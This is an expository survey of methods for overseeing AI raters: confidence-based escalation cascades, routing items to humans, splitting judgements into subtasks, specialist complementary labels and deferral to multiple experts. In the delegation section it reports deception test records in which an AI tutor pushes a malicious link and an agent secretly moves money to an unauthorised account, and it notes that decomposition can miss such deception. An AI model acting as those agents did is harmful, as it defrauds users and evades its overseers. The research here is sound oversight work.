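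Suppose an organisation accepts up to 10% disagreement between the AI and people, and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. At one threshold, 200 sample items qualify and the AI disagrees on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper limit is just under 9%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, 260 items qualify and the AI disagrees on 22, or 8.5%. That rate is below 10%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the procedure stops and keeps the earlier threshold.

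Jung and colleagues also tested leaving out the margin for luck and simply choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement was within the limit. With GPT-4 judging summaries, this met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 runs with different random samples.

In formal terms, if α is the accepted risk and δ the accepted chance of failure, the guarantee is

P(AI agrees with people | AI gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

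with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the sample. It holds for any model, provided that new items come from the same source as the sample.

### The cascade and how much it could judge

The guarantee does not depend on the model, so a cheap AI rater can go first. In the main tests, Mistral-7B judged the items it was confident about and passed the rest to GPT-3.5, which passed the items it was unsure about to GPT-4. If GPT-4 was also unsure, the system gave no verdict. The researchers set a separate threshold for each model, using only the sample items that the earlier models had passed along. They divided the accepted chance of failure equally among the three models so that the guarantee covered the whole chain.

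| Material | Target agreement | Items judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Conversations with chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Mixed comparisons that allow ties (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The method was as reliable as promised, but it left a large share of the items without a verdict. On the Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. Raising this to 80% meant leaving about a fifth of the items unjudged, and raising it to 85% meant leaving out more than a third. These models are now old, and stronger ones could probably judge more items at the same level of agreement.

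*Trust or Escalate* does not send the remaining items to people. An organisation could easily add that step, but it should expect those items to be difficult. On a sample of the Chatbot Arena items, an average of 90% of human raters sided with the majority when the system gave a verdict, and 82% when it did not. One person's opinion is therefore less reliable on the items that people would receive, so a panel may be necessary.

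The guarantee held under one realistic change, in which the sample and the new items contained answers from different chatbots. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but it judged fewer items. At a target of 90%, it judged only 31.8% of the items.

But the guarantee is an average over all the items the system judges, so the system can meet it while often failing on a particular kind of item. If deception cases make up 5% of those items and the AI is wrong about half of them, they add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall disagreement. Applying the method to deception cases separately would avoid this, but the method can't select a reliable subset if the AI's confidence doesn't indicate which of its judgments are right. If the AI's overall agreement on deception cases were then below the target, the system could meet the guarantee only by judging almost none of them.

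The method also assumes that higher confidence goes with better agreement. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), this assumption breaks down as the number of possible answers grows beyond two. The paper's remedy is to split the decision into stages and calibrate them separately.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI rater that is uncertain about an item searches the web and judges it again. Only the items that remain uncertain go to people. This should spare people the questions that a single search can answer.

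*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines a cheap AI rater that passes uncertain items to a stronger model. On 69 disputed items from JudgeBench, a test for AI raters, human adjudicators sided with OpenAI's GPT-6 on 57 and with the cheap rater on one. But all the language models tested performed close to chance, and were still confident, when judging prose without a reference answer. A confidence threshold offers little protection there, because confident mistakes never reach the stronger model or a person.

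### Agreement with people is not correctness

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* concerns what people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer. One of the paper's examples is a question about who Nikola Tesla was. The first answer calls Tesla a great electrical engineer. The second is longer, refers to Tesla as "she" and credits Tesla with discovering alternating current. Every human rater preferred the second answer, and Mistral-7B also chose it, so this counts as a success under the method.

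There may be no better standard for questions of taste than what most people prefer, but on questions of fact, requiring high agreement with people can exclude the better rater. In the fact-checking study, the human vote matched the gold labels on 80.6% of the sentences. An AI rater that matched every gold label would therefore have agreed with the human vote only 80.6% of the time, and would have failed a 90% target that a rater reproducing people's mistakes would have met.

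The same procedure can guarantee accuracy if the sample has reliable gold labels instead of ordinary human verdicts. Producing those labels requires specialists or careful research for several hundred items. An organisation that wants its AI rater to catch errors most people miss will find this extra cost hard to avoid.

### Choosing human labels by their effect on training

When verdicts will be used to train a model, their individual accuracy matters only insofar as it improves that model. HyPER, the system described in *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025), therefore routes items by their expected effect on a reward model, which learns from comparisons between answers to score new ones. It does not use the AI rater's confidence.

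The researchers built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with both human and AI labels. They trained reward models on different mixtures of these labels and measured how well they performed. They then used the results to train a second model to predict a reward model's performance based on the kinds of items that had human labels. HyPER searches for the mixture with the best predicted performance and sends people the items that need human labels in that mixture.

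On RewardBench, a test for reward models, the chosen mixtures of human and AI labels did 7% to 13% better than either kind of label alone. They also did better on other datasets and with other base models. The gain was smaller, 2% to 3%, when the reward models had to pick the best of several candidate answers.

Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This may be because AI labels are good enough for simple prompts, while the most complex ones are too hard for human raters as well. That would match Xu and colleagues' finding that the AI was least confident on questions nobody could answer. If so, a router that always sends people the hardest items would waste much of their time.

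Someone has to collect both kinds of labels for thousands of items and train many reward models before HyPER can save any human work. Its predictions also depend on the test used to measure the reward models, so a mixture of labels that is best for one purpose may not be best for another.

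## Splitting one evaluation into parts

Routing gives a whole item to one evaluator, even when judging it takes several kinds of knowledge. A doctor may be the best judge of whether medical advice suits a patient, but a program is better at checking the arithmetic in it. Instead of choosing between them, an organisation can split the judgement into evaluation subtasks and assign each one separately. This takes four steps:

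1. Decompose the judgement into questions that make sense on their own.
2. Have a model answer each question and state its confidence.
3. Send the questions on which the model is unsure to people.
4. Recombine the answers into a verdict on the whole output.

Xu and colleagues trace the approach to *factored cognition* and related proposals from 2018, in which people answer small parts of a hard problem and a model learns to imitate and extend their reasoning. Recursive summarisation was an early success in 2021. A model summarised sections of a book and then summarised the summaries, so people could check each step without reading the whole book.

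### A medical answer in four parts

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a child who weighs 24 kg, has a fever, and has been vomiting and barely drinking. The chatbot's long answer cites a guideline that recommends 10 mg per kilogram. It calculates a dose of 240 mg and converts this into 12 ml of a syrup with 20 mg per millilitre. Judging the answer involves at least four checks:

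| Part | Question | Knowledge it needs | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited facts | Does the guideline really recommend 10 mg per kilogram? | The text of the guideline | An AI rater with a search tool |
| Arithmetic | Is 24 × 10 ÷ 20 equal to 12? | None beyond calculation | A simple program |
| Fit to the patient | Is ibuprofen suitable for this child? | Clinical experience, and attention to what the answer leaves out | A doctor |
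| Tone | Would a worried parent understand the answer and feel taken seriously? | How people in this situation react | Several parents |

The last column contains guesses, which an organisation should test like any other claim about who knows what. The four results also need to be recombined carefully, because an average would hide a dangerous answer. Here the citation and the arithmetic may be perfect, but ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of a dehydrated child. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems that support caregivers, avoids this problem by listing errors that fail the whole output regardless of its other scores. It also uses different kinds of check for different qualities. For example, fixed rules check whether the system remembers things consistently, while an AI rater judges the handling of a crisis five times, and any case where the five verdicts disagree is marked for human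 review.

Whether splitting an evaluation helps depends on the quality being judged. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians judged 300 answers to real patients' questions, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on correctness was 0.90 for single sentences and 0.74 for whole answers. Their agreement on relevance to the patient's question was about 0.3 for sentences and 0.71 for whole answers. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was low either way.

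A likely explanation is that a factual error is usually in one sentence, while relevance depends on several sentences together. A missing warning isn't in any sentence, so if the chatbot never mentions dehydration, a rater who sees one sentence at a time has nothing to object to.

Splitting seems to have reduced a bias towards long answers. The physicians' answers, which were shorter than the models', scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged single sentences. But rating six sentences took about 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues found that rating only three sentences gave similar results and took about as long as rating the whole answer.

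Tone is harder to assign because people disagree about it. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of explanations for software failures, found that AI raters agreed well with human raters on whether an explanation identified the cause and a remedy, but less well on whether it was brief enough. The human raters also disagreed with each other most about brevity, so one person's judgment on such a question is a poor gold label.

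### The subtask delegation experiment

Xu and colleagues tested the full pipeline on the 122 low-confidence test items from the previous section. GPT-5-mini split each item into subtasks, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. Subtasks scoring below 0.8 went to a pool of 59 lay raters, who could also correct the model's other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

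On average, an item had 8.86 subtasks, and people had to answer 1.77 of them, or 20%. The AI's mean confidence was 0.94 on the subtasks it kept and 0.55 on those it passed on. These averages include pilot rounds. The results varied widely by type of material:

| Material | Items | People alone | AI alone | Delegation | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
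| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 21.2% |
| Three deception sets | 17 | 52.9% | 82.4% | 0% | 2.3–12.5% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 37.7% | 29.5% | |

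Delegation scored 10 points higher than people working alone on FACTS Search, 25 higher on QuALITY and 18 higher on Humanity's Last Exam. It scored 41.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond and got every deception item wrong. Overall it did worse than either people or the AI alone because of the deception items. On the other 105 items, delegation was right 36 times, people 34 and the AI 32, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

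The gain on FACTS Search is the best evidence for the method, although it amounts to two more right answers than people gave alone. Many of these questions link several facts, and each link is a natural subtask that a person can settle with a web search. The AI was unsure about nearly half of the subtasks, so people had a substantial amount to do. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam also comes from two items, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles. For both, the subtasks gave people something specific to look up.

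The gain on QuALITY is weak evidence about dividing work between people and models, because the AI kept 99.5% of the subtasks and the result only equals what it achieved without decomposition.

GPQA Diamond questions often require several constraints to fit together, such as a molecule's spectrum, its symmetry and the way to synthesise it. On some items, the AI answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.90, sent none to people and still reached a wrong answer. Part of the 41.7-point loss may instead come from the order of the answer options. The right answer was always first in this dataset, and unassisted people chose the first option on 38.2% of these questions, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice sets. This probably raised their score, and it would have helped less when people answered subtasks instead of picking an option.

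It is also unclear whether the raters saw the AI's answers. Xu and colleagues describe an interface that displayed the AI's answer to each subtask, but elsewhere they say the raters worked without seeing these answers. The experiment therefore cannot show how well people judge subtasks independently.

### When the decisive question is missing

In the deception sets, the question was whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one record, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the evaluation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and ways to deter cats. In another record, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself with high confidence.

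The model had split up the subject of the conversation, so nobody considered whether the AI was deceiving anyone. When the AI alone answered the original question, it had been right on 14 of the 17 items. Changing the confidence cut-off would not have helped much, because a router can only send people questions on the list. As *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out about fact-checking, a wrong decomposition can produce a wrong verdict even if every part is judged correctly.

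A milder version of this failure occurred on BIG-Bench. For some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into formal logic with a confidence of 1.00 but did not create a subtask for solving the puzzle. This left the hardest step to the final recombination, where no human could help.

Xu and colleagues suggest instructions that depend on the type of task. For deception, each subtask could be to check whether the assistant's behaviour in one section fits its stated goal. They also suggest limiting the list to five or six subtasks, always including the step that decides the final answer, and showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They have not yet tested these changes.

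People could also write the questions themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) recommends that people decide what matters in an answer before seeing any machine suggestions, and that models do the repetitive work of matching outputs against those criteria. This takes little human time if the same criteria suit thousands of outputs, but much more if every output needs its own list. *Thomson* (2026) describes a method that takes less human time but works only for questions that already have a gold answer, in which a model derives the criteria from that answer. This closed most of the gap between an ordinary AI rater's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other.

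A long list of claims is not necessarily thorough. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites evidence that trivial claims can inflate a score. If every claim counts equally, an answer with nine obvious truths and one dangerous false claim scores 90% for accuracy.

### How errors accumulate

Even a complete list of questions creates many opportunities for error. Suppose a judgement has N parts, each with an error rate of ε, and the errors are independent. The chance that every part is right, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out, is

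(1 − ε)ᴺ

With nine parts, about the average in the delegation experiment, and 95% accuracy on each, the chance that all nine are right is 0.95⁹, or 63%, if errors are independent. Raising that chance to 95% would require 99.4% accuracy on each part.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. If each of nine parts is right 95% of the time, the chance that all nine are right on an item can range from 55%, when no two parts fail on the same item, to 95%, when they all fail on the same items.

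The overall verdict depends on how the parts are combined. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater accepted a sentence only if every claim in it was accurate. With nine claims and a 5% error rate on each, a rule like this would wrongly reject 37% of the outputs in which every claim is true. It would accept an output with one false claim only about 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁸), because the rater would have to miss the false claim and also approve the eight true ones. This rule suits an organisation that mainly wants to avoid releasing faulty outputs and can recheck many sound ones.

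### When recombining can repair errors

One remedy is to answer each part several times and take a vote. If three independent answers are each right 95% of the time, their majority is right 99.3% of the time, and all nine parts are right 94% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an extreme use of this idea, in which the system split a puzzle into the smallest possible steps, corrected errors at each step by voting, and discarded answers whose form suggested a mistake.

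Majority voting corrects only random errors. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied a puzzle in which models made almost no errors on most steps but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. If a model is right 40% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right only 35% of the time. In the study, the models also saw each step in isolation, so they could not notice earlier mistakes.

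To address this, they gave the model some context back. When repeated answers to a step disagreed, the model also worked out the following steps, where a mistake might lead to a contradiction. OpenAI's o4-mini could then solve puzzles up to size 13, whereas the version with fully isolated steps failed beyond size 11. But like the confidence measures based on repeated answers, this check misses mistakes the model makes every time. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with largely different steps, which is a reason to give a doubtful part to a different evaluator instead of asking the same one again.

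In evaluation, too, combining the partial results can correct an error only if something conflicts with it. Suppose one rater approves the 12 ml dose of ibuprofen and another finds that the syrup's label allows at most 10 ml for a child of this weight. A model that sees both results can send them back for another check. It would have no reason to do so if both raters had made mistakes that were consistent with each other, as the confident wrong answers to subtasks in GPQA Diamond apparently were.

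It also helps to let evaluators leave a part undecided instead of making them guess yes or no. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. When the labels for these claims contained errors, abstaining damaged the final verdict much less than a confident wrong label did.

Their other main finding was that splitting significantly improved the final verdict only when each smaller claim came with the evidence relevant to it. Repeating all the evidence beside every claim did not help and often made the verdicts worse. A person who receives a subtask therefore needs the relevant passage, and finding it is another step that can go wrong.

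### Judging parts and judging wholes

AI raters have trouble finding single faults in long outputs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 of them on the work of research agents, AI systems that search for information and write reports. The study paired each of 472 examples with a copy containing one planted fault. A rater succeeded if it scored the original higher than the copy.

When the raters scored whole records or reports, the best of them succeeded on 45.7% of the faults in reasoning, 54.5% in tool use and 47.5% in the final report. These figures can't be compared with a coin flip, because giving both versions the same score counted as a failure. Many raters did not detect the fault.

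Judging one step or passage at a time helped considerably. These are the results for two of the stronger raters when they used a list of criteria:

| AI rater | Reasoning, judged whole | Reasoning, judged in parts | Report, judged whole | Report, judged in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* cites earlier research which found that splitting helps weak raters more than strong ones. Here Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from splitting than two much weaker models did, so splitting may remain useful as raters improve. However, the size of the gain depends on the criteria, and without them GPT-5.4 gained only 2.8 points on reports.

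The test probably also overstates how well part-by-part judging works, because it gave the rater the altered step or passage to judge. In ordinary use, nobody knows where the fault is, so the rater has to check every part, and each additional check can raise a false alarm.

Raters who judged single parts were better at noticing missing evidence or an agent that had stopped making progress, while raters who saw the whole output were better at noticing that a report had drifted off topic or that an agent had reflected only superficially on its work. Deception is probably also easier to notice in the whole output, since a step that looks harmless may be suspicious only in light of the agent's task. A sensible design would therefore add at least one question about the whole output to the list of subtasks.

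### Which parts to hand over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding what to delegate and to whom. It lists 11 characteristics of a task, including how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone could undo it, how much background the task requires and how much success depends on taste. The most important for splitting work is verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result.

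Under *contract-first decomposition*, the delegator must know how to verify a task's result before handing the task over. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the delegator splits the task further until each piece matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automatic test. The delegator also marks the pieces that need human judgement, taking into account that people are slower and cost more.

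This is a proposal without experiments, and the deception results reveal a gap in it. Every gardening question in the failed decomposition had an answer that someone could check, so the list would have met the requirement for verifiable answers. Tomašev and colleagues recognise a similar danger in misuse, where someone can divide a harmful aim into harmless-looking tasks and the aim may become visible only when the results are combined. An organisation therefore has to check both that each question has a verifiable answer and that the questions together cover the original one.

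Delegation adds overhead, so short, low-risk tasks may not be worth splitting. Reviewers who receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting routine work through and requiring more effort from reviewers, such as a written justification, when uncertainty or the stakes are high.

In the ibuprofen example, contract-first decomposition would break up the question of whether the drug suits the child. An AI rater could check whether the parent's message describes signs of dehydration and whether the guideline warns against ibuprofen in that case. Both answers are easy to verify against a text. The doctor would still have to read the whole exchange and consider whether anything else about the child matters, because any list written in advance could leave something out.

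## Using several specialists who each know one part

The doctor in the ibuprofen example can judge the whole answer once others have checked its parts, but for some questions no one can do that. Suppose an AI system reads the records of patients with puzzling symptoms and decides whether each illness comes from the heart, the lungs, the digestive system or the nerves. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but can often tell that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial answers.

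### Learning from a "no"

Their protocol needs one specialist for each of a question's K possible answers. For each item, a computer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the right answer is in that person's field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, which names the right answer, while a "no" gives a *complementary label*, which names one wrong answer. With four fields, about a quarter of the items get an ordinary label and the rest a complementary one.

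A complementary label often doesn't establish whether the AI was right. If the cardiologist rules out heart disease, an AI diagnosis of heart disease is wrong, but a diagnosis of lung disease may be right or wrong. Over many items, however, the AI's accuracy determines how often it avoids the excluded answer.

Let A be the AI's accuracy and q the share of items with complementary labels on which the AI avoids the excluded answer. When the AI is right, it always avoids that answer. When it is wrong, it has given one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the excluded answer is a random one of these. It therefore avoids the excluded answer with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Together, this gives

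q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Counting items gives the same result. An AI that is right on 70 of 100 items is wrong on 30. It gives the excluded answer on a third of those 30, or ten items, and avoids it on the other 90.

The estimate is correct on average but imprecise, because the formula turns an error of one percentage point in q into an error of three points in accuracy. At 70% accuracy, 100 ordinary labels give a standard error of 4.6 points, and 100 complementary labels give one of 9 points. The number of complementary labels needed to match one ordinary label is

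1 + (K − 2)/A

which here is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9. The number rises quickly with more answers and a weaker AI. With 16 possible answers and 20% accuracy, it is 71.

### Combining the two kinds of label

Since the protocol produces both kinds of label, Yin and colleagues calculate an accuracy from each and take a weighted average. Each estimate's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, the square of its standard error. Suppose there are 1,000 items with four possible answers each, specialists answer one question about each item, and the AI's accuracy is 70%. The roughly 250 ordinary labels give a standard error of 2.9 points, and the 750 complementary labels give one of 3.3 points. The weights are then 56% and 44%, and the combined standard error is 2.2 points, the same as about 444 ordinary labels would give.

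The ideal weights depend on the accuracy being estimated, so in practice they come from the first rough estimates. A second method finds the accuracy that makes both sets of results most likely. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates in the experiments.

An organisation that wants to test only one AI can do so more directly by asking the specialist whose field covers the AI's answer. If the AI diagnosed lung disease, a lung specialist's "yes" or "no" settles whether it was right, and 1,000 such questions would give a standard error of only 1.4 points. If the organisation instead chooses specialists at random, the labels don't depend on any AI's answers, so it can reuse them to test other models. The question also doesn't reveal the AI's opinion to the specialist.

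### Results on benchmarks, financial reports and medical texts

No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from answer keys, so the results test the statistics and not the people. They first estimated the accuracy of two small OpenAI models on multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Test | All ordinary labels | 300 ordinary labels | 300 complementary labels | Combined |
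|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 44.9% ± 2.4 |
| Mathematics with written reasoning | 83.9% | 84.9% ± 2.1 | 80.4% ± 5.0 | 83.9% ± 1.6 |

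The figures after ± are standard errors, and GPQA had 120 labels of each kind instead of 300. On average, the combined estimate was 1.4 points away from the accuracy measured with all labels, compared with 1.9 points for ordinary labels alone. But it used many more labels. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten possible answers, lowering the standard error from 2.4 to 1.8 points took 2,700 complementary labels.

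These labels can be weak, as in the financial test, where the AI had to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. An analyst for each industry could serve as a specialist on this task. The published standard errors imply about 31 ordinary and 465 complementary labels. The accuracy estimate from the complementary labels alone was 10.8%, with a standard error of 16.5 points, so it was almost uninformative. Adding the complementary labels to the ordinary ones lowered the standard error only from 7.1 to 6.5 points. On a larger version of the dataset, with 3,269 reports, it fell from 2.9 to 2.6 points.

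The method did better at sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, where the AI was correct about 70% of the time. Its estimated accuracy was 70.4% ± 1.0 with ordinary labels and 69.7% ± 0.7 with the combination.

### Using exclusions to improve an AI system

Complementary labels can also guide the design of AI agents. Yin and colleagues used ADAS and AFlow, two existing programs that search for good ways to combine prompts and model calls. The programs generate a design, test it on a set of questions and use the score to generate better ones. The score is usually accuracy on ordinary labels, but the researchers based it on complementary labels instead. The resulting agents beat handmade designs on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts.

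This is encouraging, but the comparison was with hand-made designs, so some of the gain may come from the search rather than the labels. The researchers tried two scores, q and the accuracy calculated from it, and reported whichever did better. With ADAS, q did better on GPQA (47.2% versus 42.4%), while the calculated accuracy did better on medical abstracts (67.8% versus 61.6%).

They attribute the differences to larger random errors in the calculated accuracy. But the formula never changes the order of two designs tested on the same labels, because a higher q always means a higher calculated accuracy. The choice of score could therefore matter only if the search program uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Otherwise the differences are probably chance variation between searches.

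### What happens when specialists make mistakes

The formula assumes that a specialist never excludes the right answer. If a share e of the complementary labels do exclude it, and these mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the estimate is too low by

e × (KA − 1)

Suppose each of four specialists misses 10% of the cases in their own field. Out of 1,000 items, 250 go to the right specialist, who wrongly says "no" to 25 of them. About 3.2% of the complementary labels are then wrong, and an AI with 70% accuracy appears to have about 64%.

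The opposite mistake, claiming a case from another field, does more harm when there are many fields. Suppose each of 16 specialists claims 5% of the cases from other fields. Out of 1,600 items, about 100 go to the right specialist and 1,500 go to the wrong one. The wrong specialists claim 75 of those 1,500. Even if the right specialists claim all 100 of theirs, 75 of the 175 ordinary labels are wrong.

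*CLImage* (2023) is a collection of complementary labels for everyday images, made by online workers who saw four possible labels for an image and chose one that did not fit. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) reports that, on images from ten categories, the workers excluded the right label 3.93% of the time, compared with 10% for random clicking. With ten possible answers, even a 3.93% error rate would make an AI with 70% accuracy appear to have 46%. Specialists answering a question about their own field might do better than online workers, though medical records are also harder than everyday images.

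*CLImage* also shows why a computer should choose which label to ask workers about. Workers who could choose which label to exclude preferred obvious mismatches, such as an animal label for a picture of a vehicle. An AI would nearly always avoid such obviously wrong answers, so an accuracy estimate based on them would be too high.

In the protocol, specialists can't choose which answer to consider, but the choice stops being random if, for example, neurologists are so busy that they leave many of their questions unanswered. Yin and colleagues mention existing methods for handling biased or mistaken complementary labels but have not built them into their own method.

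The protocol also requires a complete list of possible answers. Outside medicine, the researchers suggest the example of a software fault of unknown cause, where engineers can each rule out their own component. But the fault might come from an interaction between two components. Every engineer could then truthfully say "no", and the formula would still give the AI an average accuracy of 1/K on such items, even though none of the listed answers is right. An illness that affects both the heart and the lungs causes a different problem, because two specialists could say "yes". Many AI outputs, such as essays or plans, have no list of possible answers.

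### Choosing among several experts

Random assignment works for estimating average accuracy, but to get the right verdict on a particular item, an organisation needs the evaluator most likely to judge it correctly. Learning to defer can be extended to choose among several experts. The system estimates each expert's chance of being right on the item and sends it to the expert with the highest chance, unless the AI's own chance is higher.

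Suppose an AI rater has a 75% chance of correctly judging a claim about a drug patent, a pharmacist has a 60% chance, and a patent lawyer has a 90% chance. The lawyer should judge that claim. For a claim about the drug's side effects, the pharmacist might have a 90% chance and the lawyer 40%, so the pharmacist should judge it.

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, studied how to learn these estimates. They extended the single-expert method that treats "ask the human" as one more answer, so that each expert has a share alongside the possible verdicts and all the shares add up to 1. An expert's estimated accuracy is then

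expert's share ÷ (1 − sum of all experts' shares)

This makes the estimates depend on one another. If two experts are right 80% and 60% of the time, their ideal shares are 0.33 and 0.25. If training mistakenly gives the weaker expert a share of 0.35, with the extra taken from the verdicts, the estimate for the stronger expert rises from 80% to 105%, even though its own share has not changed. Making a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert keeps an error in one estimate from affecting the others, although Verma and colleagues found trade-offs between the two approaches in practice.

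They also considered cases where asking several people is little more burdensome than asking one, for instance when everyone can answer a message at the same time. In these cases, their system chooses a group of experts for each item, and the group's size can vary.

Training can also teach a system to overlook experts with rare knowledge. Some methods credit only one expert per training item, the one who already has the highest score among those who were right. Montreuil and colleagues proved that such training lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right. For example, if a general physician and a specialist in a rare disease both judge an item correctly, but the physician's score starts slightly higher, the physician gets the credit. The gap then widens, and the system may eventually stop consulting the specialist. In simulations, the system kept consulting rare specialists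 when it estimated each expert's accuracy separately.

### Learning without asking everyone

Standard training needs every expert's answer to every training item. With 26 experts and 1,000 items, that is 26,000 answers. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this to at most one answer per item. Their method keeps a set of routing rules that still fit the data and works as follows:

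1. Pick one expert at random for the item.
2. Check how much the remaining rules disagree about that expert. The more they disagree, the more likely the system is to ask.
3. If the system asks, give the answer more weight the less likely it was to be asked for. With ten experts and a 50% chance of asking the one picked, the answer counts 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 20 times.
4. Drop the rules that now fit clearly worse than the best one.

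On ten datasets, the method was about as accurate as asking every expert, and it needed roughly 35–40% of the answers with two experts and less than 30% with more. But the simulated experts were unusually easy to tell apart, since each was always right about one category and guessed on the others. The method also requires every training item to already have a gold label, so it only reduces the expert time spent finding out who knows what.

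### Experts who come and go

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* describes a system that keeps learning while its experts change. For each item, it considers only the available experts, and it learns only whether the evaluator it chose was right. It usually picks the evaluator with the highest score but makes some random choices to detect changes. In the version with a proven guarantee, about 10% of choices are random after 1,000 items and 1% after a million.

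One experiment tested a variant on 100,000 news articles in four categories. Three simulated experts each knew two categories at the start, and their knowledge gradually shifted. One, for example, moved from categories 1 and 2 to 3 and 4. The system kept sending articles to experts who were likely to be right, and its overall accuracy rose while the experts were changing.

Experts can also be present but too busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the delay to other items in the cost of asking an expert. Suppose a wrong answer costs $20 and the AI is right 85% of the time at a given level of confidence, so letting it answer costs $3 on average. If a review costs $1 and no other items are waiting, the item should go to an expert. If a long queue raises the cost of review to $4, the AI should answer.

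Their system estimates the AI's reliability only from the items that experts review. A few lucky answers could make that estimate too high, and the system would then stop collecting the reviews that could reveal the mistake. To prevent this, it uses a cautious lower estimate of the AI's accuracy until it has enough evidence. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue for expert review into account greatly reduced costs when experts could not keep up. However, the method assumes that experts are always right and uses a single queue for all of them, so handling a shortage of one kind of specialist would require a separate queue.

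### Copies, complements and specialists among AI raters

A panel of AI raters presents a similar choice, since some of its members may only repeat what the others have already found. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, sort candidates into three roles by how much they add to the panel that already exists:

- A *copy* adds nothing useful.
- A *complement* improves verdicts across all items.
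- A *specialist* improves them mainly on one kind of item.

A rater's role therefore depends on who is already on the panel, and even a strong rater can be a copy.

Zhu and colleagues find the roles by collecting every rater's verdicts on a small set of items with gold labels. They use one part of the set to learn which outcome usually goes with each combination of verdicts, and another part to measure how much each additional rater lowers the squared error. They add the rater that lowers it most to the panel, and repeat this until no remaining rater lowers it by more than a chosen threshold. They then run the same search for each kind of item to find specialists. The kind of item must be recognisable before the specialist is asked, for instance from its source or the result of an automatic check.

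| Task | Best single rater | All raters | Selected raters | Raters used per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers, some of them deliberately misleading (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 of 7 |
| Recognising unsafe responses (JailbreakBench) | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 of 7 |
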